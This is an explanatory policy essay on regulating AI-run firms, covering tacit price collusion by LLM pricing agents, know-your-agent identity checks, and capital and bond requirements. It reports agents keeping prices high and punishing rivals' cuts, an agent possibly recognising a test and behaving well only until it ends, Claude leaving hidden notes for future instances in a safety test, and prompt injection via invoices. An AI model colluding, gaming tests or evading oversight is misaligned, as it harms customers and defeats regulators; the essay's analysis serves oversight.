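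The extra profit can be large. In the pricing game that most researchers in this field use, two sellers each earn about $22 a round when they compete and about $33 when both charge 22% more, a rise of 46%. If the agent in the worked example earned that much more on all its business, its growth would rise from 20% to about 29% a year, and it would hold half of all wealth after 19 years instead of 28. This assumes that its rivals in every market keep prices just as high. Those rivals would profit too, so the agent would pull ahead of everyone except them.

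### Why parallel pricing is lawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act and similar state laws ban agreements between competitors to fix prices. Courts do not need a written contract to find an agreement. *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market*, on the legal blog SCOCAblog, explains that they can infer one from circumstantial evidence such as an exchange of confidential data. But similar prices alone are not enough to prove an agreement. If one petrol station raises its price by five cents and the station across the road follows an hour later, neither has broken the law, even if each expected the other's move and drivers end up paying as much as a cartel would charge.

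One reason for allowing tacit collusion is that a court would struggle to write a better rule for sellers to follow. A seller that can see its rival's price cannot sensibly ignore it, so a judge would have to order the seller to act against its own interest. Another reason is that people have found tacit collusion hard to sustain. Managers miss price changes and misjudge their rivals, and without talking they may never settle on one of the many high prices they could charge. Cartels therefore tend to hold meetings and send emails, which investigators can find.

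AI agents could remove much of this difficulty because they can track every rival's price continuously and respond within minutes. SCOCAblog reports that Amazon already changes prices more than 2.5 million times a day.

### How reward and punishment keep prices high

Suppose two sellers offer similar goods to 100 possible customers, and each item costs $1 to make. If each seller chooses the price that earns it the most given the other's price, both charge $1.47. This is the competitive price, or Nash equilibrium, because neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both businesses would charge $1.92.

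Now suppose both sellers charge $1.80 and each earns about $32.70 a round. If one cuts its price to $1.61, it takes customers from the other and earns about $36.40. But the rival can respond by dropping to $1.47 and staying there, after which each earns only $22.30. The seller that cut its price first gains $3.70 once and then earns about $10.40 less in every later round.

Whether the cut pays depends on the seller's patience. Economists measure this with a discount factor, the value today of a dollar earned in the next round. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, show that a high price can last only if both sellers' discount factors are at least

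(profit from cheating − profit from colluding) / (profit from cheating − profit from competing).

The threshold here is 3.7/14.1, or 0.26, so a seller keeps its price up if it values a dollar in the next round at 26 cents or more today. The threshold is higher if the rival might not notice a price cut. If the rival notices only one cut in ten, the seller must value that dollar at 78 cents or more to keep its price up.

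An agent that changes its prices every hour would easily meet either threshold, since a dollar an hour from now is worth almost as much as a dollar now. But the theory shows only that high prices can last once sellers have reached them, so experiments are needed to find out whether agents will reach them.

### From trial and error to language models

Emilio Calvano and three other economists provided the best-known early evidence in 2020. They had pairs of Q-learning programs compete by setting prices. A Q-learning program learns by trying prices at random and recording how profitable each one has been in each situation. Without communicating, the pairs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to answer a price cut with a price war. Few shops would have used such programs, however, because they needed long training and began by setting prices almost at random.

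Large language models can set sensible prices from the start. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes in detail how Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested GPT-4 in the same game. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw the last 100 rounds and its own notes, but could not send messages. The researchers always told the agents to seek the highest long-run profit. In 21 runs they also told them to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, and in another 21 they pointed out that a lower price could increase sales.

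Prices rose above the competitive level under both instructions, and the instruction about profitability brought profits closer to a monopolist's. The agents often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this worry affected their prices, the researchers reset finished games to an earlier round and inserted the worry into an agent's notes. The agent then set a significantly higher price.

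Garra repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect. Average prices were above the competitive level in 76% of games with the instruction about profitability, but in only 29% with the instruction about sales. An owner's wording can therefore determine whether prices are high or competitive, even if the owner never thinks about collusion.

### Does collusion survive when the agents differ?

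Most early experiments paired identical agents, but real competitors differ. Keppo and colleagues tested several differences using a version of DeepSeek-R1. They ran ten games of up to 1,000 rounds for each difference. They told a patient agent to value a dollar in the next round at 95 cents, and a short-sighted agent to consider only the current round.

Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price, or 7% more if only one could see the other's past prices. A patient agent and a short-sighted one charged 10% more. When a language model competed with a Q-learning program, the two never settled on a common price. Their prices ended 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8% above if it was still learning.

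The researchers also tested larger groups of patient agents and report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. But they compared every result with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The last two columns of the table correct for this using the experiment's demand formula.

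| Patient agents | Average price | Reported rise over $1.47 | Competitive price for that many sellers | Rise over that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Five agents therefore seem less competitive than the reported 3% suggests. Their prices had not settled after 1,000 rounds, and the $1.51 is an average of the lowest price in each game's final round. The general pattern still holds from three agents upwards, and it matches experiments in which people played similar games.

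When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, prices still ended 21% above the competitive level, so the difference in ability did not help customers. The larger model kept its price fairly steady, and the smaller one gradually learned to follow it.

Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage competitors to use different kinds of algorithm. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives reason to doubt that using different companies' language models would be enough. Lee tested the cheapest models from four providers in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers used Claude, or all four used Gemini, they captured 72% to 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. Sellers captured 24% when they all used DeepSeek and none when they all used GPT. Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. Adding Gemini, which opened with the highest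 prices, increased it, and only a market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

GPT pushed prices up but took the smallest share of the extra profit in mixed markets. DeepSeek took the largest, followed by Claude and Gemini. If all four reinvested their profits, models that followed others' price rises would outgrow those that led them, so an agent that grows by colluding would do best to let another agent raise prices first.

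Copies of one agent might collude more steadily. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) gave two agents the same strategic advice and had another language model rewrite it after each set of games. After three rewrites, the agents' prices were steadier and each agent's profit was closer to the monopoly level, though their combined profit hardly changed. The advice also worked in new markets. Rival companies would not normally share advice like this, but an enterprise that had split into ten firms could give it to every copy of its agent.

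### Punishment or a misreading of the market?

Sellers can charge high prices without making high profits. When Keppo and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged an average of $2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price and well above the $1.92 that a monopolist would charge. So many customers would leave at that price that, by the game's demand formula, each seller would earn only about 7% more than under competition. Customers would be much worse off, but the agents would have little extra to reinvest.

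Tran and Yu (2026) developed a test to distinguish collusion from this kind of mistake in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* They copy a game in progress and force one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single round. If both agents were charging $1.81 and one drops to $1.63, a rival that enforces the high price should respond by cutting its price too. They then compare the copy with the original game to see whether the rival responded and whether the first cut was profitable.

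By this test, the Q-learning programs colluded. When one agent cut its price, the other responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the agent that cut first lost money. But of the nine language models that Tran and Yu tested without further training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Most of the others seemed to set prices by crude rules. When Tran and Yu multiplied all money amounts by ten, six of seven results changed relative to the competitive price, although a seller that understands its market should be unaffected by a change of currency units.

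Agents' explanations were a poor guide to their behavior. Several models wrote about price wars and retaliation but never retaliated. Prices and profits could also be misleading. Tran and Yu trained one copy of a small model against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that often undercut it. Each copy then played against itself, and both pairs earned about 50% more than under competition. In the first pair, neither agent responded to a price cut, so undercutting would have been profitable. In the second, the agents matched cuts, and in four of nine training runs this made a 10% cut unprofitable.

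A regulator would need to know whether the agents punish price cuts. If they don't, a new seller can end the high prices by charging less, and an AI-run firm that prices well can take its rivals' customers. If they do, a new seller can expect a price war. GPT-5.2 was the only leading commercial model in the pricing test, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight games. But it is older than the GPT-6.2 Astra that ran some of the businesses described earlier, so the finding that most models didn't punish price cuts may be weak evidence about current agents.

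### What the new cases and laws cover

Even if an AI agent punished every price cut by a rival, that alone would not be an agreement. American courts and lawmakers have dealt mainly with competitors that use the same pricing software or give it confidential data.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued competing Las Vegas hotels that had licensed pricing software from the same company. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld the dismissal in 2025. The court reasoned that the software only made recommendations and that the guests did not claim it relied on rivals' confidential information, according to Bershteyn, Kreiner and colleagues (2026) in *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*. Their law firm, Skadden, represented one of the defendants. The court added that an agreement among the hotels to follow the recommendations would have been illegal, according to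 National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Risk* (2026).

In July 2026, another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, allowed a similar case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed (*Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.*). Guests alleged that the hotels gave current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to a common platform, knew that their competitors did the same, and nearly always followed its recommendations. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls the Third Circuit the first appeals court to let such a claim survive a motion to dismiss. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official welcomed the use of familiar principles, but warned that prosecutors in a criminal case must prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt. Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that these claims can proceed if the software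 pools competitors' confidential data, and otherwise fail.

The Justice Department's case against RealPage also concerned pooled data. RealPage's software used confidential information from competing landlords to recommend rents. SCOCAblog reports that the landlords supplied data on more than 16 million homes. Under a settlement proposed in 2025, RealPage would stop using current confidential data to recommend rents and would no longer press landlords to accept its recommendations. It could still train its models on confidential data at least 12 months old and use public data freely.

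California went further with AB 325, which took effect in January 2026. The law covers any "common pricing algorithm", a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It bans using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt its recommendations. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out that the law does not exempt public data. The law also makes cases easier to bring, since plaintiffs no longer need to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for a company to $6 million or twice the gain or loss, whichever is greater.

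Now suppose three grocers each run an AI agent that reads the others' prices on their websites. The agents learn that cutting prices starts a price war, so they stop cutting them. The grocers share no confidential data, so the theory of the hotel and RealPage cases doesn't cover them. If they all rent the same language model, it might count as a common pricing algorithm in California, but prosecutors would still have to prove an agreement or coercion, and this example involves neither.

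Lawmakers left this gap deliberately. The original version of AB 325 would have banned any pricing algorithm that several competitors used in the same market, whatever data it used. Lawmakers removed that ban, which SCOCAblog attributes to fears of punishing useful software. An agent can use the same technology to track rivals' prices whether it aims to undercut them or keep prices high.

### Should agents need a certificate before setting prices?

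The position paper *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes closing the gap by testing agents before they set prices. Under this proposal, an agent would be presumed to collude until its owner shows otherwise.

The argument rests partly on experiments with a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Two agents told only to maximize profit captured 44% of the extra profit a monopolist could earn. Telling them to avoid collusion cut that share to 19% but raised their average price from $1.67 to $1.90, which left both the firms and their customers worse off. The same paper reports that the instruction worked better with GPT-5.4, and when Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini not to collude, its price fell to $1.04, close to cost. But firms have little reason to give that instruction, and officials would struggle to check whether they had.

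Reading an agent's reasoning may not help officials either. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it more or less collusive. The model captured between 1% and 78% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, but a second language model that read its reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. The paper concludes that officials should judge agents by what they do. The certificate it proposes would depend on an agent's prices and profits in secret, regularly updated tests against many kinds of rival. It would apply to one fixed set of instructions, and changing them would void it.

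One objection is that this would hold machines to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully follow a competitor's price. The paper replies that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it difficult, and that this reason disappears if AI agents find it easy. The reply is sound if they do find it easy, but the experiments haven't settled that. Two identical agents often keep prices high, but larger or more varied groups do so less reliably, and Tran and Yu found that most of the models they tested did not punish price cuts. The evidence therefore supports a rule for markets with only two or three sellers better than a rule for every agent that sets a price.

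The proposed test also measures too little. In Tran and Yu's experiment, GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, but its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level, so it might pass a test based on profits and prices. Officials could reduce this risk by adding forced price cuts to the test. An agent might still recognize the test and behave competitively until it was over, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and lowered their emissions during them. A certificate tied to fixed instructions would also be less suitable for an agent like Luna, which hires staff and chooses stock, than for one that only sets prices.

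Penalties are an alternative. Garra tested three remedies on the DeepSeek agents. A warning lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting the damages a court might be expected to award brought prices close to that level. Adding a third seller that set prices at random worked best. But courts cannot award damages for lawful conduct, so lawmakers would first have to change the rule on agreements. SCOCAblog discusses making firms liable if they knew, or should have known, that their algorithms made collusion easier. It warns that firms might then avoid finding out how their agents set prices. Mandatory testing would make that harder, because each firm would have its agent's results on file.

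## What would know-your-agent rules require?

Know-your-agent (KYA) rules would require businesses to verify an AI agent's identity, its authority and the human responsible for it before dealing with the agent. The idea comes from the "know your customer" checks that banks make. A pricing test for AI agents is of little use unless officials can tell which agent set a price and who is responsible for it. Licences, size caps and taxes depend on the same information.

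### How banks check their customers

Money laundering means disguising where criminal money came from. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards for fighting it, and most countries write them into their own laws. Under these standards, a bank must identify each new customer from reliable documents or records. If the customer is a company, the bank must also look for the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it.

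Many countries set the ownership threshold at 25%. Suppose Maria owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of a grocery business. Her indirect stake is 30% (0.6 × 0.5), so the grocer's bank has to identify her. If five people owned 20% each, none would reach the threshold. American rules cover this case by also making banks identify one person who helps to run the company. Under this rule, an AI-run firm would have to name a human even if an AI made every decision.

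The bank then monitors the account for payments that don't fit the customer, such as a corner shop sending large sums abroad. It reports suspicious activity to a government unit and must not warn the customer. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Banks must also report cash deposits over $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid that report is a crime even if the money was earned legally. For example, a shopkeeper breaks the law by ​depositing $27,000 in three parts of $9,000 to avoid the report.

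### How much criminal money do the checks stop?

The checks seem to stop very little. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of illicit money flows, and probably about 0.2%. Europol found that EU countries confiscated 1.1% of estimated criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, estimated that compliance cost $206 billion worldwide in 2023. The researcher Ronald Pol calculated in 2020 that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the amount of criminal money recovered.

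Nobody knows how much criminal money there is, so these percentages are rough. They also leave out crimes that the checks deterred. Some of the checks are plainly weak. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for a fee. Of the replies they received, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none at all.

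A size cap would fail if officials enforced it this poorly. The enterprise that split into ten firms gained $80 million a year by keeping $900 million above the cap, and it would lose only about $10 million a year if officials recovered 1.1% of that excess annually. But a cap may be easier to enforce than laundering rules, because a launderer has to hide money only until it looks legitimate, while a growing firm has to hold assets and trade for decades.

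### One payment, step by step

Suppose the grocer's AI agent asks a bank to pay a supplier $40,000 for coffee. The bank first needs to know which agent is asking, so the agent sends an ID with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to cheat. An attacker could alter a genuine ID on its way to the bank, forge one in a trusted company's name, or attach one agent's genuine ID to another agent. The signature lets the bank detect the first two. To stop the third, the bank also needs proof that the ID belongs to the agent that sent the payment order.

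The name of the AI model would not be enough to identify an agent. Developers can compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, from a model's internal numbers, but *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that all agents running the same release share it. The grocer's agent would have the same fingerprint as the agents of thousands of unrelated shops.

Next, the bank needs to know who is responsible for the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests linking each action to the agent's user, its developer and the company that runs it. For the coffee, the user is the grocery company, and the bank's ordinary customer checks lead from that company to Maria.

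The bank must then find out what the agent is allowed to do. Suppose the company has signed a mandate that lets the agent pay approved suppliers up to $50,000 at a time and $200,000 a month until 31 December. Without a copy of the mandate, the bank can see what the agent spent but not what the customer authorised, a problem that a conference panel discussed in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

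The agent has already paid out $150,000 this month, so the $40,000 coffee order brings the total to $190,000 and the bank approves it. A second order of the same size would bring the total to $230,000, and the bank would refuse it. Ordinary software should make this decision, not another AI agent. According to an International Monetary Fund note described in *‘Know your agent’* (Gordon, 2026), AI agents can respond differently to the same prompt, but a payment system must give the same answer every time.

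Maria can also cancel the mandate. A cancelled mandate's signature still looks genuine, so the bank has to check before every payment that the mandate is still valid. If the agent has given helpers some of its spending power, the cancellation must apply to them too. The bank keeps a record of the agent, the company, the mandate and the payment in case of a later dispute.

### What goes into an agent ID

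Chan and colleagues propose an ID that combines a unique identifier with information about the agent, such as its safety certificates and past incidents. Each ID refers to an "instance", which is roughly one chat session. Two sessions with the same model get different IDs because they can behave differently, for example if an attacker hijacks one of them.

In one scenario, an agent malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum could block it, but it would move on to others. If the agent has an ID, the forums can all report the same agent to the company that runs it, which can shut it down.

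An ID could also link an agent to any agents it creates, which would help enforce a size cap. If one agent set up ten others to manage ten firms, the links would reveal their common origin even if the firms had different owners. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a user could avoid the link by copying the text of an old session into a new one. An agent might do something similar itself. Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which Claude expected to lose its memory and tried to leave hidden notes for future instances. Agents that people run on their own computers are another problem, because no outside company is in a position to issue the ID.

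A single session is too short to be the unit for a size cap. A shop's agent may go through thousands of sessions in a year, so officials would have to add up assets by company and by human owner. That requires only what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, not thick identity, which sorts agents by their goals.

### Stronger checks for weightier acts

*Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (Kurz, 2026) proposes a tiered scheme that covers people, who can act and be sued; companies, which can be sued but act only through people or machines; and machines, which can act but cannot be sued. A machine could therefore do nothing of legal consequence unless it was attached to a person or company. A company whose chain of control reached no identified human would stay dormant, which would rule out the LLC that Ann left to her AI agent.

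The scheme has seven levels of evidence. The lowest is a person's own word, followed by an automated check and an official register. The next levels are a trained checker, online or in person, and then a notary or public official, again online or in person. A company can rank no higher than the humans who authorise its act. If two directors must both sign, and a notary has met one while the other has only typed in a name, the company gets the lowest level. If either director can sign alone, the company can rely on the one the notary met.

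The amount of evidence required for an act depends on how exposed it is to deception, multiplied by how serious its consequences are. Joining a forum might require only a contact address, while selling a building would require much more. Kurz argues that this is better than demanding the strongest proof from everyone at the start, which collects unnecessary data and excludes people who cannot provide that proof.

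This works well for checking individual payments but badly for limiting a firm's growth. A firm can become very large through millions of $40 sales, none of which would require a strong check. To support a size cap, the scheme would have to require more evidence as a firm's total assets grew, even if each transaction stayed small. Kurz presents the scheme as a design to be evaluated, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

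### Law and industry practice in late 2026

Regulators are still working out what to require, though companies that sell KYA products may describe them as meeting a legal standard. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) summarises guidance that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in November 2026. Under the guidance, financial firms should work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments from agents at all. Firms and their senior managers remain responsible, but the summary mentions no particular form of agent ID.

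*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA commissioned to examine AI in consumer finance, recommended that the regulator lay the foundations for finance run by agents. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review found that Britain does not define agent identity and has no standard way for customers to delegate authority to agents. The review calls for this authority to be limited, revocable and verifiable, and warns that private standards may not work with one another. The FCA has since said it will develop a framework covering identity and delegated authority, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

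Other officials are at a similar stage. On 2 September, American lawmakers discussed agents that move money, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that officials on opposite sides of the world were asking how firms can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money.

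The FATF's *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes* studies new threats and does not set a standard for identifying agents. Kurz notes that the FATF's existing standards let a bank rely on another firm's customer checks but leave the bank responsible for them. A bank that trusted a card network's approval of an agent would therefore probably still be responsible for any mistake about the customer. Kurz also describes American guidelines and European rules that grade proof of identity, but these do not create a general ID for AI agents.

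Companies are doing most of the practical work. In September 2026 Ant International, Mastercard and Visa began developing a shared way to recognise trusted agents. Gordon reports that they are working through a platform convened by Singapore's central bank, though the bank's role does not make the result law. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) describes products that Visa and Mastercard have also released for managing the risks of AI agents. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes pilots by Visa, J.P. Morgan's Kinexys and two business-payments companies.

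Speakers at a June conference warned that banks had not built their identity controls for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to know whether agent IDs would work at scale, and the pilots have not yet shown whether they do.

### What identity rules add to a size cap

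An identity check does not by itself slow a firm's growth. The grocer's agent could pass every check, obey its mandate and still earn 20% a year. But officials need to know who is behind each company to enforce a size cap, tax an owner's total wealth or refuse a second licence to the same agent.

The break-even chance of detection for the enterprise that split into ten firms was 80% a year if investigators could link only two of them and 9% if they could link all ten. A register that let investigators link five firms would lower that chance from 80% to 20%, because they could then seize $400 million.

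### Borrowed names and stolen keys

Britain's public register of beneficial owners shows how easily ownership records can mislead. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found more than 4,000 listed owners under the age of two, and five people who supposedly controlled over 6,000 companies. Britain began to phase in compulsory identity checks in November 2025. The checks should stop companies from listing infants, but an adult who lends their name for a fee would still pass.

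Kurz's highest level of evidence has the same weakness, since a notary can confirm who a director is without knowing whether the director ever looks at the accounts. Regulators could flag anyone who answers for hundreds of companies, but to catch ten people who each answer for one, they would need evidence of control, such as who can dismiss the agent and who receives the profits. Chan and colleagues also warn that people could lend out agent IDs, or use a valid one to buy something for somebody else.

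*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could steal agent IDs. An attacker could also trick Maria's agent without stealing its ID, by hiding instructions in a web page or an invoice. The bank would then receive a genuine signature on an order that Maria did not want. The monthly limit in her mandate would cap the loss, and a list of approved suppliers would make the money harder to divert.

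AI also makes it easier to open accounts under false names. The law firm TLT, summarising the FATF study, warns that deepfakes can defeat the video checks banks use to confirm that a customer is a live person. Meeting customers in person would help but cost more. None of these checks would apply to an agent that paid from an unhosted wallet, a cryptocurrency account that no company holds for its user.

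### America's missing ownership register

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a government register of beneficial owners. The act exempted large businesses, but only those with more than 20 full-time US employees and more than $5 million in revenue. An AI-run firm with three employees would normally have had to report its owners no matter how much it earned.

In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from its ownership-reporting rule, which had originally covered about 32 million companies. Foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report, but they no longer had to name American owners.

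Banks still have a separate duty to ask companies who owns them, despite the exemption, but each bank sees only its own customers. If Maria owned ten firms, each with a different bank, every bank could identify her correctly and none would know about her other nine firms. Officials could ask all the banks, but only after they had a reason to suspect her. A size cap on AI-run firms would therefore need either its own ownership register or a reversal of the exemption.

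### The case for privacy

An agent that shops, books doctor's appointments and renews subscriptions for someone leaves a detailed record of their life. Chan and colleagues warn that outsiders could identify users from the times and details of an agent's actions, and that a government could force the company running the agent to reveal users' identities. Businesses might also use the records to rank people and unfairly refuse service to some. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps at a slower rate.

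In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to registers of beneficial owners, because the people behind a company keep their right to privacy. Authorities still have access, so they could still add up one owner's firms. But journalists and rivals would find it harder to notice links that officials had missed.

Exempting small payments would protect most households, but it would encourage firms to split large payments into small ones, as some people do with cash deposits. A cap on company size can avoid much of this conflict. To enforce it, officials need to know who controls a company and how much it owns, which they can learn from yearly accounts and an ownership register without seeing what anyone's agent bought.

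## Would capital requirements, bonds and compulsory insurance limit growth?

Officials who know what a company owns can also set a capital requirement, which is a minimum amount of the owners' own money that the firm must hold against its risks. Lawmakers can also make a firm deposit money that it forfeits for misconduct, or buy insurance to compensate people it might harm. These rules are mainly meant to make firms careful, but they also tie up or use up money that an AI-run firm could reinvest.

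### When a firm has too little to lose

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes, so liability does little to deter it. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a firm treats any liability larger than its assets as equal to its assets.

Suppose an AI-run delivery firm has a 10% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident. A safety system costing $0.5 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. The system would prevent $0.9 million of expected harm a year (9% of $10 million), so it is worth buying. But a firm with $1 million can lose no more than that, so the system saves it $0.09 million a year. The firm will buy the system only if it has more than about $5.6 million to lose (0.5/0.09).

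Some judgment-proof firms should not be in business. Suppose the delivery firm earns $0.3 million a year before safety costs and damages. Even with the safety system, it costs society $0.6 million a year ($0.5 million for the system and $0.1 million in expected harm), which is more than it earns. But if it skips the system and has only $1 million to lose, it expects to pay just $0.1 million a year in damages, so it makes a profit of $0.2 million and stays open.

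In this example, the firm pays for every accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that this rule gives firms a stronger incentive to take care, because doing so frees them from liability altogether. It would lower the amount the firm needs to have at stake from $5.6 million to $5 million.

Splitting a firm into separate companies makes the problem worse. A firm with $10 million would buy the safety system, but not if it first moved the delivery business into a separate company with $1 million.

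Lawmakers could require the delivery firm to hold $5.6 million. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that the best minimum is always below the full harm, because a higher one shuts out too many useful businesses. A chemical plant might be able to cause millions of dollars of damage but have an expected loss of only $100,000. A $2 million minimum would exclude owners who could easily pay the $100,000. Kim and Koh found that when care reduces the size of an accident, not its likelihood, it can be best to ban judgment-proof parties completely.

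A judgment-proof firm, one with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause, can reinvest what it saves on safety, so it may outgrow more careful rivals. But its assets grow too, and once they pass $5.6 million, buying the safety system is in its own interest. A fixed minimum capital requirement would therefore remove an unfair advantage from small firms but barely affect large ones.

### How a capital ratio slows growth

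A capital ratio requires the owners' own funds to be at least a share *k* of the firm's assets, so the firm can borrow only the rest. The dollar amount required rises as the firm grows. Banks already face such rules.

Suppose a firm has $100 million of assets, of which $10 million is its own money and $90 million is borrowed. It earns a profit of 2% of assets, or $2 million, and retains all of it. Its own funds rise to $12 million, which at *k* = 10% can support $120 million of assets, so the firm can grow by 20%. If *k* were 20%, the firm would start with $20 million of its own money. The same $2 million profit would raise this to $22 million, enough to support $110 million of assets, so the firm could grow by only 10%. In general, if profit is a share *r* of assets, growth from retained profit is at most *r*/*k* a year.

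If the ratio were doubled, the agent in the worked example would therefore take 61 years to acquire half of all wealth, instead of 28. This overstates the effect, because a firm that borrows less also pays less interest. The table shows both calculations, with an interest rate of 5% in the last two columns.

| Own funds as a share of assets | Yearly growth if profit stays at 2% of assets | Years to half of all wealth | Yearly growth after saving interest | Years to half of all wealth |
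|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 28 | 20% | 28 |
| 20% | 10% | 61 | 12.5% | 47 |
| 40% | 5% | 159 | 8.75% | 72 |
| 100% | 2% | Never | 6.5% | 106 |

The rule slows growth but doesn't limit a firm's final size. It also has no effect on a firm that borrows nothing, because *k* is already 100%. If an agent earns 20% a year on its own money, no capital ratio can slow its growth below 20%. The ratio would still stop the agent from borrowing to grow faster. If it borrowed half of its assets at 5%, it would grow at 35% a year. Owners can also sell new shares to grow the firm faster than retained profit allows.

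### Higher ratios for larger banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began to raise *k* for the largest banks. International rules require a bank's common shareholders to provide funds worth 7% of its risk-weighted assets, including a standard buffer. The most important banks must add a surcharge of 1 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on a score for size, cross-border business, complexity, links with other banks and how hard the bank would be to replace. American rules can produce a higher surcharge, and JPMorgan's reached 4.5 points in 2024.

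A bank with a profit of 1.4% of risk-weighted assets could grow by 20% a year at a capital ratio of 7%, but by only 13% at 10.5%. In practice the effect has been uneven. Giovanni Favara, Ivan Ivanov and Marcelo Rezende found in 2021 that American banks with capital surcharges cut their lending to companies relative to other banks. The companies mostly borrowed elsewhere, so the surcharges moved business away from the largest banks at little cost to borrowers. Markus Behn and colleagues found that some banks shrank the activities that count towards the surcharge at the end of the year, when regulators calculate the score that determines it.

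In the most relevant study, Tirupam Goel, Ulf Lewrick and Aakriti Mathur found that only the less profitable banks reduced their scores in response to the rules, while the more profitable ones kept expanding much like similar banks outside the rules. JPMorgan fits this pattern. It faced the highest surcharge of any American bank but still outgrew its main rivals during the Wells Fargo cap. An AI agent that outgrew everyone else would by definition be unusually profitable, so a surcharge of this size would probably restrain it less than its rivals.

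### Bonds and staked deposits

A surety bond is a promise by a third party to pay if a firm fails to meet an obligation. American law has required such bonds on large federal building contracts since 1935. The builder pays a surety company a fee, and the surety compensates the government if the builder does not finish. The surety can then reclaim the money from the builder, whereas an insurer normally bears the loss itself.

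If the delivery firm deposited $5 million of its owners' cash on top of its $1 million, it would have $6 million at stake and would buy the safety system. If it posted a $5 million surety bond instead, it would still have only $1 million to lose, because the surety could reclaim only what the firm had. The surety would bear the rest, so it would have a reason to insist on the safety system before signing.

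Bonds fail when officials accept weak ones. Some American states let large coal companies promise to clean up their mines instead of putting down a deposit. Three of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of these promises outstanding. Officials had trusted the companies because they were big, and an exemption based on size would be wrong in a rule meant to restrain large firms.

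On some blockchains, software holds the deposit and imposes the penalty. People who help to run Ethereum lock up, or stake, at least 32 units of its currency, and the software destroys part of the stake if they approve two conflicting records. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI agents that trade with one another. Agents that misbehaved would lose their stakes and their ability to receive small payments, and a progressive tax would discourage monopolies. Ruan works for the foundation behind the system, which has its own token. The paper illustrates the design with a worked scenario, not a live trial.

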